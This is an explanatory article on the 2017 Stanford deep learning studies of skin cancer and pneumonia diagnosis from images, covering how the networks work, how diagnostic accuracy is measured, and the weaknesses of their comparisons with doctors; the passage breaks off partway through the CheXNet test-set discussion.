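# Deep learning for diagnosing skin cancer and chest disease: the 2017 Stanford results and the safety questions that followed

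## Image classifiers and how diagnostic accuracy is measured

Deep learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which software learns to recognise patterns from large numbers of examples. In 2017 two groups at Stanford University applied it to medical images. In *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017) reported that their software told skin cancers from harmless growths about as well as 21 dermatologists. In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) reported that theirs detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than the average of four radiologists, the doctors who interpret such images. Both groups tested their software on stored images, not on patients in a clinic. The significance of the results for patients depends on what the software computes and how the researchers scored it.

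### From an image to a probability

Both programs are convolutional neural networks (CNNs). A digital image is a grid of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel, or three if the image is in colour. A CNN passes this grid through many layers of simple arithmetic and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each disease.

The classifiers find patterns in an image mainly through convolution layers, which Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues (2018) explain for radiologists in *Convolutional neural networks*. A convolution layer holds a set of kernels, small grids of numbers that typically measure 3 × 3. The software places a kernel over one patch of the image, multiplies each kernel value by the pixel value under it and adds up the products. It then moves the kernel along by a pixel and repeats the calculation. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the patch resembles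 the kernel's pattern. One kernel might detect vertical edges and another might detect outlines. The software then sets every negative value to zero, because without a step like this a stack of layers would be no more powerful than a single one. Pooling layers shrink the maps, commonly by keeping only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block. Over many layers (CheXNet has 121), the patterns grow from edges into complicated shapes that cover large parts of the image, because each layer works on the maps from the layer before.

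The last layer reduces the final feature maps to a score, z, and a fixed function converts the score into a probability. For a yes-or-no question, this is usually the sigmoid, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which converts a score of 0 to 0.5 and a score of 2 to 0.88. For a choice among many classes, a different function makes the probabilities add up to 1. The skin network had 757 classes, many of them narrow subtypes, and Esteva and colleagues calculated the probability of a broad class such as melanoma by adding up the probabilities of its subtypes.

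### Training against labels

Nobody writes the kernels by hand. A CNN has millions of adjustable values, and training is the search for values that bring the outputs close to the labels, the answers attached to the training images. For each image the software computes a loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the label. If y is 1 for a diseased image and 0 for a healthy one, and p is the network's output, the usual loss for a yes-or-no question is

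L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

If an image shows disease, an output of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and an output of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates how a small change in each adjustable value would change the loss, and the software then shifts each value slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many times over the whole training set.

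The only medical knowledge in this procedure comes from the labels. If a label is wrong, training pushes the network towards the wrong answer. If a hospital's marker tends to appear on the X-rays of sick patients, the network can lower its loss by relying on the marker.

The output is also not automatically a patient's risk. Images with a pneumonia label are a small minority of CheXNet's training set, so Rajpurkar and colleagues weighted the loss to make the groups with and without the label count equally. Under their formula, an ideally trained network would output 0.5 for an image whose real chance of showing pneumonia was only the training-set average. Such outputs can still rank images from least to most suspicious, but a doctor who read 0.5 as a 50% chance would greatly overestimate the risk.

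Researchers normally divide their images into three parts. They train the network on the first, choose among versions of it on the second and, ideally, use the third only once, for the final test. This guards against overfitting, in which a network memorises quirks of its training images and does worse on new ones. It works only if no patient's images appear in more than one part, and both Stanford groups took care to avoid such overlap. The term "validation" can cause confusion because computer scientists use it for the choosing stage and doctors use it for the final test. Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, recommend "internal testing" for images held back from the original collection and "external testing" for images from somewhere else, such as another hospital.

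Labelled medical images are expensive because experts have to label them, so researchers commonly use transfer learning. They start with a network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million everyday photographs in 1,000 categories, replace its last layer, and continue training on medical images. They reason that the early layers detect edges and similar features, which are useful in any picture. Some researchers freeze the old kernels and train only the new final layer, but both Stanford groups used fine-tuning, in which training adjusts the whole network.

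Esteva and colleagues described this procedure as "optimal given the amount of data available". That was an assumption, and later evidence weakened it. *Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) compared networks with and without ImageNet pretraining on two large medical imaging tasks and found that pretraining did little to improve performance. Small, simple networks did about as well as the standard large ones. Some of the differences that pretraining did make came from the standard networks being larger than necessary, not from reusing features. Pretraining on everyday photographs is therefore a weak reason to trust a network on X-rays, at least where there are plenty of X-rays to train on.

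### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

A doctor must either act on the output or not, so someone has to choose an operating threshold, the probability above which the software calls a case positive. Every case then falls into one of four groups: true positives (TP, diseased and flagged), false negatives (FN, diseased but missed), false positives (FP, disease-free but flagged) and true negatives (TN, disease-free and cleared). The usual measures include sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that the software flags; specificity, the share of disease-free cases that it clears; and positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged cases that have the disease.

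PPV depends heavily on prevalence, the share of the people tested who have the disease. The table shows this for a hypothetical test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, used on two hypothetical groups of 1,000 people.

| | Formula | Prevalence 40% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | | 360 | 18 |
| False negatives | | 40 | 2 |
| False positives | | 60 | 98 |
| True negatives | | 540 | 882 |
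| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 90% | 90% |
| PPV | TP / (TP + FP) | 86% | 16% |
| F1 score | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.88 | 0.26 |

In the group with 2% prevalence there are 49 healthy people for every sick one, and a 10% error rate among so many healthy people produces far more false alarms than there are cases to find. Five out of six people with a positive result are well. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, give the general formula:

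PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The example assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when prevalence changes. *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve* points out that this holds only if disease status alone affects the test result. In real clinics, other factors affect it too. For example, patients referred to a specialist by a family doctor may have larger and more obvious cancers than people at a routine check, so software moved from one setting to the other could lose sensitivity as well as PPV.

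### Thresholds, the ROC curve and F1

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Monaghan and colleagues illustrate this with a study of 2,162 men that used the density of a blood marker, PSA, to decide who needed a prostate biopsy. A cut-off of 0.05 gave a sensitivity of 99.6% and a specificity of 3%, a cut-off of 0.08 gave 98% and 16%, and a cut-off of 0.15 gave 72% and 57%. The best cut-off depends on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to do a needless biopsy.

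Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, express that judgement as a number. Their example is a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, to help surgeons choose between a more and a less extensive operation. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each woman with cancer who gets the operation she needs. In general, a threshold t implies that a false alarm does t/(1 − t) times as much harm as a true positive does good. When clinicians from several countries discussed the ovarian model, their thresholds ranged from 5% to 40%. Van Calster and colleagues object to the common practice of choosing the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, because it treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, which they almost never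 are in medicine.

Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting results for all of them. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate (1 − specificity) as the threshold runs from 1 down to 0. The area under the curve (AUC) is 0.5 for a test no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. It is also the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher output than a randomly chosen healthy one. A doctor who answers yes or no is a single point on the same plot, and Esteva and colleagues counted the software as better than any dermatologist whose point lay below its curve. This comparison slightly favors the software, because in use it would run at one threshold, fixed in advance.

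AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. Van Calster and colleagues note that if their ovarian model's probabilities were all a hundred times smaller, the AUC would not change, but the model would advise even women at extreme risk against the larger operation. Researchers disagree about whether AUC also misleads when a disease is rare. Kocak, Klontzas and colleagues, in *Evaluation metrics in medical imaging AI*, say that the many true negatives inflate it. Van Calster and colleagues reject this, and they are right on the arithmetic, because the false-positive rate is a share of the healthy, so adding more healthy people of the same kind does not change the curve. PPV does fall, but AUC does not measure PPV. The practical advice is much the same either way. Cuocolo (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, advises radiologists to read AUC, sensitivity and specificity together with measures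 that depend on prevalence, calculated for the population in which the software will be used.

The F1 score, on which Rajpurkar and colleagues based their comparison with radiologists, is the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity. Kocak and colleagues recommend it as a balanced measure at a fixed threshold. Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 measures, and F1 was the only one to fail both of their criteria, in part because it ignores true negatives. For the invented test above, F1 drops from 0.88 to 0.26 between the two groups, although the test is the same. In the 2% group, F1 rises to 0.95 if one treats "healthy" as the condition to find. F1 also gives a missed case and a false alarm equal weight. If that weighting is acceptable, F1 can fairly rank two readers of the same images, but a single F1 value gives very little information about how either would do elsewhere.

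### What counts as the right answer

All these measures compare a test's results with a reference standard, which is the answer that researchers take as true. Tejani and colleagues prefer this term to "ground truth", which suggests a certainty that medical labels often lack.

A biopsy gives the closest to a certain diagnosis, because a pathologist examines the tissue itself under a microscope rather than the image that the software is judging. But a lesion has a biopsy result only if a doctor found it worrying enough to biopsy, so a test set made of such lesions leaves out most of the ordinary spots that people bring to a clinic. Esteva and colleagues used biopsy results for their main comparison. Where they had only dermatologists' labels, they called the accuracy figures "inconclusive".

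A radiologist's report gives one doctor's opinion, formed during care and often with access to the patient's history. Reports are attractive for training because there are so many of them. CheXNet was trained on ChestX-ray14, a US National Institutes of Health collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Software produced the labels in this collection by extracting diagnoses from radiologists' reports, so a label can be wrong because the radiologist made a mistake or because the software extracted the wrong diagnosis.

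In a panel, several experts read the same image and researchers combine their answers, for instance by majority vote. This reduces the effect of individual errors but not of errors the experts share, and *Deep learning for cardiac CT segmentation for congenital heart disease* adds that majority votes can be biased when the members differ in expertise. Pneumonia is hard to identify on an X-ray because it often looks vague and resembles other conditions. CheXNet's test used four radiologists' readings as the reference standard. A high score against such a standard shows that the software agrees with radiologists, but does not establish whether the patients had pneumonia.

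### The order of evidence

Researchers can test diagnostic software in several ways, which run roughly from cheap and early to expensive and late:

- In a reader study, doctors and software judge the same stored images, which shows whether the software matches the reference standard as often as the doctors do.
- In an external test, researchers run the software on images from hospitals that supplied no training data, to find out whether its accuracy survives a change of patients and equipment.
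- In a prospective study, they enrol patients as they come, with the analysis planned beforehand, and measure how accurate the software is on the cases that a clinic really receives.
- In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients get care with the software and which without, so that researchers can tell whether the software itself changes what happens to patients.
- Through monitoring after release, hospitals and manufacturers find out whether performance holds up as patients, machines and the software itself change.

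The stages differ enough to have separate reporting guidelines. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) sets out what accuracy studies should disclose, and *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* lists other guidelines for early clinical use and for trials. A product can also go through the stages more than once. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* describes breast X-ray software that evaluators tested on stored images and then monitored on new ones, while the developer updated the model.

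Both 2017 comparisons were reader studies. Esteva and colleagues wrote that the method still needed testing in a real clinic, on the full range of lesions doctors see there.

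## The 2017 skin cancer classifier and its comparison with dermatologists

Dermatologists usually begin a skin cancer diagnosis by examining a suspicious spot by eye, often through a dermatoscope (a handheld magnifier). If they still suspect cancer, they take a biopsy. Esteva and colleagues set out to automate the visual examination. Most earlier programs had learned from fewer than a thousand images, and their designers had often chosen by hand which features to measure. The Stanford group instead trained one CNN directly on pixels and disease names, using a collection about a hundred times larger than earlier ones.

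### The images and their labels

The collection held 129,450 images of 2,032 skin diseases, drawn from 18 online repositories curated by clinicians and from Stanford's hospital. Dermoscopy images, taken through a dermatoscope, made up 3,374 of the total. The others were ordinary photographs, with the usual variation in zoom, angle and lighting.

The labels varied in quality too. Biopsies had confirmed the diagnoses in the images from Stanford, the University of Edinburgh's Dermofit library and the ISIC archive, an international collection of dermoscopy images. Dermatologists had labeled the other online images, not necessarily on the basis of a biopsy.

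Many lesions appeared in several photographs. To avoid overlap between the parts of the collection, Esteva and colleagues linked any two images that seemed to belong together, judging by file metadata, repository records and visual similarity, and kept each linked group on one side of the split. They reserved 1,942 biopsy-confirmed images for the final test and used 127,463 for training and validation. (These add up to 45 fewer than the stated total, a small gap that they did not explain.)

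### From 2,032 diseases to 757 classes

Esteva and colleagues looked for a way to group the 2,032 diseases into classes finer than "benign" and "malignant". Some diseases had too few images for a network to learn them separately, but using only those two classes would have discarded the detail in the labels.

Their dermatologists first arranged the diseases in a tree. They began with individual diseases and merged those that resembled each other, both to the eye and clinically, until everything joined up under three main branches: benign growths, malignant growths and conditions that are not growths at all, such as inflammation. A short algorithm then cut the tree into training classes:

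1. Start at the top of the tree and count the images in the whole branch.
2. If there are fewer than 1,000, make the branch a single training class.
3. If there are more, go down to each smaller branch and repeat.

This produced 757 classes. Rare forms of melanoma, such as amelanotic melanoma, which lacks the usual dark pigment, could have a class of their own. The 127,463 images come to an average of about 170 per class, so many classes must have been small. Esteva and colleagues were therefore wrong to write that the procedure keeps the average class slightly below the 1,000-image limit.

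The network was Inception v3, a CNN designed at Google. It had already trained on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, and its top five predictions included the correct label for 93% of them. Esteva and colleagues fine-tuned it on the skin images, which they shrank to 299 × 299 pixels. To keep the network from depending on a mole's orientation, they also rotated each training image by a random angle, cropped it and flipped it half of the time. This gave up to 720 versions of each image, from 360 possible angles, each flipped or unflipped.

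The network's 757 probabilities add up along the tree, so that the probability of any branch u is the sum over the smaller branches v directly beneath it:

P(u) = Σ P(v)

In an example from Esteva and colleagues, seven benign classes have probabilities of 0.1, 0.05, 0.05, 0.3, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05, which add up to a 0.6 probability of "benign".

### A first comparison with two dermatologists

Esteva and colleagues first checked the network by nine-fold cross-validation. They divided the training and validation images into nine parts, trained on eight, measured accuracy on the ninth, and repeated this until each part had been tested once. For comparison, two dermatologists sorted 180 images into the three main branches of the tree and another 180 into the nine groups on the level below, each of which contains diseases with similar treatments.

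| | Three classes | Nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 33% | 11% |
| Dermatologist 1 | 65.6% | 53.3% |
| Dermatologist 2 | 66.0% | 55.0% |
| Network trained directly on the broad classes | 69.4% | 48.9% |
| Network trained on the 757 fine classes | 72.1% | 55.4% |

The table gives good evidence that the fine classes improved accuracy, by almost three points on the three-class task and more than six on the nine-class task. It is much weaker evidence about how the network compares with dermatologists. A score of 66% on 180 images has a margin of error of about seven points either way, so the network's lead on three classes could be luck, and its 0.4-point lead on nine classes is far too small to show a difference.

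Esteva and colleagues called the comparison inconclusive for a different reason: many of the labels were dermatologists' opinions, so a dermatologist who disagreed with a label might have been right. The network also had an advantage, because it had trained on labels from the same repositories and could pick up the habits of the people who wrote them. They thought the exercise did show that the network was learning something relevant. The network and the doctors also made similar mistakes, often confusing melanomas with harmless moles and putting many other conditions into the inflammatory group.

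### The test on biopsied lesions

For the main comparison with dermatologists, Esteva and colleagues used only lesions with a biopsy result and set two tasks. The first was to distinguish keratinocyte carcinomas, the most common skin cancers, from seborrheic keratoses, which are harmless wart-like growths. The second was to distinguish melanomas from nevi, or ordinary moles. Melanomas make up fewer than 5% of skin cancers in the United States but cause about 75% of skin cancer deaths. The group ran the melanoma task twice, once with photographs and once with dermoscopy images.

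The Stanford researchers drew 140 images for each test. A dermatologist who did not know the diagnoses then removed the images with too little resolution, because doctors need a larger picture than the network does. For each remaining image, the dermatologists taking the test chose either to biopsy or treat the lesion, or to reassure the patient. The researchers later ran the network alone on all their biopsy-confirmed test images.

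| Test | Images shown to dermatologists | Malignant | Dermatologists | Full set, network only | Malignant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carcinoma, photographs | 135 | 48% | 25 | 707 | 64% |
| Melanoma, photographs | 130 | 25% | 22 | 225 | 26% |
| Melanoma, dermoscopy | 111 | 64% | 21 | 1,010 | 9% |

The network's AUC was above 0.91 in all three tests, and most dermatologists' points lay below its curve. The group also asked the dermatologists a slightly different question, whether each lesion was malignant or benign, and got similar results. On that question the network outperformed the average dermatologist by about one standard deviation, a little more for carcinomas and a little less for melanomas. The abstract's phrase "on par with all tested experts" is a loose summary, because the network did better than most of them and worse than some.

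The test sets were small for a claim of this kind. The melanoma test with photographs contained 33 melanomas. A dermatologist who caught 30 of them would have a measured sensitivity of 91%, but the true figure could plausibly be between 76% and 97%. Esteva and colleagues gave no confidence intervals for the network's AUC. They justified the number of images by citing the ImageNet competition, which tests with 50 to 100 images per class. That convention is for ranking programs across 1,000 kinds of object and has no bearing on how precisely one needs to know a doctor's sensitivity.

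"Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks" reports that the AUC changed by less than 0.03 between the smaller samples and the full test sets. This gives the results some support, but the full sets include the images in the smaller samples, and no dermatologist read the full sets. The full dermoscopy set has 88 malignant lesions among 1,010, so a random draw of 140 should contain about 12, but the sample that the dermatologists saw had 71. The draw must have favoured malignant lesions in some way that the published methods don't describe.

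Such a change in the mix can leave the AUC unchanged, but it changes the positive predictive value (PPV). A reader with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would have a PPV of 94% on the set of 111 images and 46% on the set of 1,010.

For nine example images, Esteva and colleagues also mapped how strongly a small change in each pixel would alter the network's loss. The influential pixels lay mostly on the lesions, and healthy skin and background had little influence. Nine examples cannot rule out that the network relied on something else in other images, such as the rulers that dermatologists often place beside a suspicious spot.

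### What the test left out

The two-way tests were easier than diagnosis in a clinic, where nobody supplies the type of lesion in advance. For each test image, Esteva and colleagues already knew whether the lesion was epidermal (the carcinoma task) or melanocytic (the melanoma task), and they used only the network's outputs for classes of that type. If the network had assigned most of its probability for a melanoma to eczema, that probability would not have counted. In the nine-class exercise, placing lesions in the inflammatory group was one of the network's most common errors, an error it could not make in the two-way tests.

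Testing on biopsied lesions affected the scores in both directions. The test included few plainly harmless spots, so both the dermatologists and the network probably had lower specificity than they would have in practice. When a dermatologist chose "biopsy" for a benign lesion, it counted as a false positive, even though the doctor who had seen the patient made the same decision. The test also excluded cancers that no doctor had found suspicious, so the measured sensitivity does not cover them.

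The images in the test and validation sets were also better than average, because the group removed blurry and distant ones, although it kept them for training. A clinic can retake a poor photograph only if someone notices the problem.

It is also doubtful that this was an external test. Esteva and colleagues described the sources of the test images as independent, but they listed the same three sources, Stanford, Edinburgh and ISIC, for the whole collection. Only 1,010 of the 3,374 dermoscopy images were in the test set, so the network presumably trained on the others, and many of those probably came from the same archive as the test images. The group made sure that no lesion appeared in both the training and test sets, but did not show that the network would work on images from a hospital absent from the training data.

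The dermatologists also had to work without most of the information they normally use. They could not feel the spot, compare it with the patient's other moles, or ask how long it had been there and whether it had changed. Esteva and colleagues acknowledged that a diagnosis draws on such context and said they had restricted the comparison to images. They wrote, "Further research is necessary to evaluate performance in a real-world, clinical setting". No patient's care depended on the answers given by the doctors or the network.

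### The average dermatologist

Each published plot also has a point for the average dermatologist, which shows the mean sensitivity and mean specificity of all the readers. This point fell below the network's curve, and Esteva and colleagues wrote that the network "outperforms the average of the dermatologists". The comparison is unfair to the dermatologists because the curve bows outward, so the average of several points on it would fall below it.

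Two doctors can be equally good at telling cancers from harmless lesions but differ in how readily they order a biopsy, which puts them at different points on the same ROC curve. Because the curve bows outwards, a straight line between two points on it runs below the curve, and the average of any group of points spread along the curve also falls below it.

Take three hypothetical doctors who all lie exactly on the curve sensitivity = (1 − specificity)^0.1, which has an AUC of 0.91.

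| | Specificity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor A, who seldom orders a biopsy | 99% | 63% |
| Doctor B | 90% | 79% |
| Doctor C, who orders many | 60% | 91% |
| "Average doctor" | 83% | 78% |
| Software on the same curve, set to 83% specificity | 83% | 84% |

The software is no better than any of the three doctors, since they all lie on the same ROC curve. Yet at the doctors' average specificity, its sensitivity is six points higher than their average. At their average sensitivity, its specificity would be 92%, compared with their 83%. The gap arises entirely because the doctors use different thresholds. If all three used the same one, they would share a single point on the curve, and their average would be that point.

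Merry, Riddle and Warren (2021), in *Human Versus Machine*, extend the argument by imagining a model that is slightly worse than some human at every threshold. The humans' average can still fall below the model's ROC curve, which would lead a researcher to declare the model superior. The paper lists the Stanford skin study among the highly cited papers that compare people and machines by ROC analysis. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, cite a systematic review in which at least 70% of publications comparing doctors with AI reported averages of this kind.

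Oakden-Rayner and Palmer propose a remedy from meta-analysis, where researchers have long had to combine studies that used different thresholds. They fit a single summary ROC curve to all the readers' points instead of averaging sensitivity and specificity separately, with a margin of error that reflects the number of both readers and images. They applied this to the 22 dermatologists in the melanoma test, reading the points off the published figure by eye. The dermatologists' summary curve had an AUC of 0.97 (confidence interval 0.96 to 0.98), against 0.94 for the network. By their count, only 4 of the 22 dermatologists performed worse than the "average" point meant to represent them.

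The re-analysis shows that the average point represented the dermatologists poorly as a group, and that the plots cannot support a claim of superiority over dermatologists in general. It does not show that the dermatologists outperformed the network, because a summary curve covers every threshold, including many that no dermatologist used, and its shape there comes from the formula rather than from any doctor's answers. Merry and colleagues object to representing a group of doctors by one ROC curve partly for this reason, because doctors cluster in the range that suits their practice. The higher AUC is also compatible with Esteva and colleagues' observation that most individual dermatologists fell below the network's curve, if the fitted curve gains its advantage at thresholds that no dermatologist used.

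Merry and colleagues prefer to compare every doctor's point with every point on the software's curve, and work out which does the least harm for each range of prevalence and of how harmful the two kinds of error are relative to each other. This doesn't require choosing a threshold for the software beforehand, and the software can be the better choice in one range and a doctor in another.

Later reader studies have nevertheless also found that AI and dermatologists perform roughly equally. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* reports pooled sensitivity of 86.3% and specificity of 78.4% for AI, compared with 84.2% and 74.4% for expert dermatologists. The differences are small but statistically significant. Only one of the studies in that comparison was prospective, but by 2026 *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma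 Diagnostics* included 11 prospective studies, five of which reported the software's performance.

### Phones and universal access

Esteva and colleagues suggest in their abstract that smartphones could provide "low-cost universal access to vital diagnostic care", citing a forecast of 6.3 billion smartphone subscriptions by 2021. They did not test a phone app or pictures that patients had taken of themselves. The case for phones was that the network had trained on such varied photographs that differences in zoom, angle and lighting should not matter much. That was a reasonable hope, but the test set was a poor way to check it because it had no blurry or distant pictures.

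The university's announcement, Stanford News' *Deep learning algorithm does as well as dermatologists in identifying skin cancer* (2017), opens with someone who has a strange mole, lives far from a doctor and may not be able to afford a visit. For that person, a smartphone diagnosis "could be lifesaving". Sebastian Thrun, the senior computer scientist on the project, recalled thinking that it was no longer just a class project but a chance to do something great for humanity. Susan Swetter, a Stanford dermatologist and co-author, gave the strongest warning from anyone on the team in the same announcement, saying that "rigorous prospective validation of the algorithm is necessary" before doctors or patients used it.

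Press coverage did not always include this warning. The BBC, in *Cancer AI is ‘incredibly exciting’* (2017), reported that the scientists would now test their findings in clinics and believed the technology could eventually turn anyone's smartphone into a cancer scanner. Mukherjee (2017), in *Stanford’s Artificial Intelligence Is Nearly as Good as Your Dermatologist*, told Fortune readers that the software could tell "if your rash is a cancer concern", although the biopsy-confirmed tests had included no rashes. The headline of Smithsonian Magazine's *Robo-Dermatologist Diagnoses Skin Cancer With Expert Accuracy* did not mention that the accuracy was measured on photographs. At the end of the year, Axios (2017) was still repeating the comparison with 21 dermatologists, and gave the number of training images as almost 13,000, too low by a factor of ten.

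Nature published the study alongside a commentary by Sancy Leachman, of Oregon Health and Science University, and Glenn Merlino, of the US National Cancer Institute. According to Fricker, who covered the study for the cancer news service ecancer, they thought a phone app could bring cheap assessments to more people than existing medical care reaches, and they expected a real version of Star Trek's handheld diagnostic device before long. They also worried that medical staff might become technicians who only carry out the machine's decisions.

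Users of a public phone app would choose which spots to photograph, and far fewer of those spots would be cancers than the 25% to 64% among the cases the dermatologists saw in the study. Most alarms could then be false, even if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. False reassurance would be more dangerous, because it could deter someone who might otherwise have gone to a doctor.

### Whether others could check the result

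Independent researchers could obtain only part of the material. Esteva and colleagues directed readers to the ISIC archive and the Edinburgh library for the test images. The training and validation images were not public because the group had used them with permission, but the group said some might be available on request if Stanford's hospital agreed. The published availability statement covers only images, not the program code or the trained network's weights, the adjustable values set during training. Esteva, Kuprel and Novoa's *Correction* (2017), published later that year, concerned only the funding acknowledgements.

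The methods section describes the training in enough detail for others to build a similar network, but not an identical one. For example, the published algorithm, taken literally, creates no class for a single disease with 1,000 or more images, so anyone following it has to guess what the group did in such cases. Without the weights, nobody outside the group could test whether the 2017 network still matched dermatologists on new patients.

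Later researchers therefore tested imitations of the 2017 classifier. Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, trained an Inception v3 network on the same kinds of sources with similar settings and called it DeepDerm. It had an AUC of 0.88 on images held back from its own collection. On 656 new images of lesions that Stanford doctors had biopsied, chosen to include more dark skin and more uncommon diseases, the AUC fell to 0.56, barely better than chance. The images were hard for dermatologists too, and the combined votes of three reached an AUC of only 0.72. Daneshjou and colleagues published their networks' parameters and evaluation code in *Diverse Dermatology Images (Code)* (2022).

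Chiou, Omiye and colleagues, in *Multimodal Image Dataset for AI-based Skin Cancer (MIDAS) Benchmarking*, tested another version of DeepDerm, built on a different architecture with 836 classes. They photographed the lesions of 796 patients at Stanford and the Cleveland Clinic, mostly with phones and tablets, and also with dermatoscopes. The network correctly sorted 43.3% of the biopsied lesions into benign, malignant and non-neoplastic, compared with the 72.1% that Esteva and colleagues had reported. It identified 28% of the malignant lesions. It most often mistook cancers for non-neoplastic lesions, an error that the two-way tests of 2017 had excluded. It recognised 30% of malignant lesions in pictures taken from 15 centimetres and 17% in pictures taken from 30 centimetres.

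These results are evidence against the method, but they do not show how the original network would have performed. Daneshjou and colleagues trained their network directly on "benign" and "malignant", without the fine classes that had improved accuracy in 2017, and the mix of diseases in both new collections differed from the mix in the old one. Novoa, Ko and Swetter worked on the 2017 paper and both later studies, but the later studies still tested a reconstruction of the network.

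## The 2017 pneumonia detector and its comparison with radiologists

Ten months after the skin cancer paper, Rajpurkar and colleagues made the bolder claim that their software beat specialists. The National Institutes of Health released the ChestX-ray14 collection on 26 September 2017, and the group posted its paper online, without peer review, seven weeks later on 14 November. The university's announcement, *Algorithm better at diagnosing pneumonia than radiologists* (Kubota, 2017), reported that the group needed a week to beat earlier programs on 10 of the collection's 14 findings, and just over a month to beat them on all 14.

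### The network

CheXNet is a DenseNet-121, a CNN with 121 layers and about seven million adjustable values. A DenseNet groups its layers into blocks, and each layer receives the feature maps of all earlier layers in its block. A late layer can therefore use the simple edges that an early layer detected, and during training the corrections reach the early layers by a short route, so the deep network is easier to train.

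Rajpurkar and colleagues fine-tuned a DenseNet pretrained on ImageNet, using batches of 16 X-rays. Whenever the loss on the validation images stopped falling, they cut the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, to a tenth of its value. They kept the version of the model with the lowest validation loss.

The Stanford group also shrank every X-ray to 224 × 224 pixels. The images in ChestX-ray14 measure 1,024 pixels across, so each pixel of the network's input stands for about 21 original ones. Small nodules may be lost at that size, though large cloudy patches remain visible. *Will the computer see you now*, by Gichoya and Borstelmann, summarises an online journal club of 24 January 2018, where radiologists and programmers discussed CheXNet with most of its authors. Jeremy Howard of the teaching site Fast.ai, a panellist, argued that larger images work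 better in medicine and that nobody had a reason to stay at 224 pixels. The Stanford group used 512 pixels in its next study.

Pneumonia labels are so rare in the training set that, without weights in the loss, a network could do well by giving every image a probability near zero. The weighted loss is

L = −w₊ y log p − w₋ (1 − y) log(1 − p)

Here w₊ = N/(P + N) and w₋ = P/(P + N), where P and N are the numbers of training images with and without the pneumonia label. If one image in 100 had the label, a mistake on an image with the label would count 99 times as much as an equal mistake on an image without it.

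For a comparison with earlier programs, the group built an extended version with 14 outputs, one for each finding in the collection. Each output has its own sigmoid, so one X-ray can score highly for several findings at once. The loss is the sum of 14 separate losses, this time without weights:

L = Σ [−y_c log p_c − (1 − y_c) log(1 − p_c)], summed over the findings c

The group tested this version on a fifth of the collection. Its AUC ranged from 0.73 for infiltration, a vague term for hazy areas in the lung, to 0.94 for emphysema, a disease that leaves the lungs overinflated. For pneumonia it was 0.768, compared with 0.713 for the best earlier program. CheXNet scored higher than the earlier programs on all 14 findings, although its margin on consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus) was only 0.002. The test measured agreement with the collection's software-extracted labels, many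 of which are wrong.

### The heatmaps

CheXNet also produces a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marks the parts of the X-ray that raised the score most. The method, class activation mapping, uses the feature maps from the last convolution layer. In a DenseNet-121 with this input size, there are 1,024 of them, each a 7 × 7 grid. To score a finding c, the network averages each map f_k to a single number, multiplies that number by a weight w_(c,k), and adds up the products. The heatmap applies the same weights to the whole maps, before any averaging:

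M_c = Σ w_(c,k) f_k, summed over the maps k

The average of M_c over its 49 cells equals the score that goes into the sigmoid, apart from a constant. The heatmap is therefore an exact but coarse breakdown of the score by location. Each cell covers roughly 146 × 146 pixels of the original X-ray, and the smooth colours in the published pictures come from enlarging the grid.

A heatmap shows which part of an X-ray influenced the network's output, but not which feature in that area it responded to. One example in the CheXNet paper shows a patient with a pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) and a chest tube, the drain used to treat it. In the caption, a radiologist says the network detected the abnormal lung. Gichoya and Borstelmann point out that most X-rays with a pneumothorax label also contain a tube, and ask which of the two the network was learning to recognise. In an example from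 the CheXNet group's 2018 study, the network correctly identified a pneumothorax, but its heatmap centred on the tube.

Pranav Rajpurkar told the trade magazine Practical Patient Care that the heatmaps were "a big jump" in convincing experts that the software works. They are useful for catching errors like the one with the tube. But the group published only a handful, too few to show how often the network relied on the right part of an image.

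### Four radiologists and 420 X-rays

The group set aside 420 X-rays from 389 patients for the comparison with doctors. Gichoya and Borstelmann report that the sampling guaranteed at least 50 images with each of the 14 labels, so disease was far more common in the test set than in the collection as a whole. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer estimate that about 60 of the images showed pneumonia.

The test patients may also have been unusually ill. The training, validation and test sets together include all 30,805 patients in ChestX-ray14 but leave out 6,712 of its images, probably because the Stanford group discarded the test patients' other X-rays. If so, those 389 patients had about 18 X-rays each, five times the average, and many of them must have been seriously ill for a long time, unlike most people who see a doctor about a new cough.

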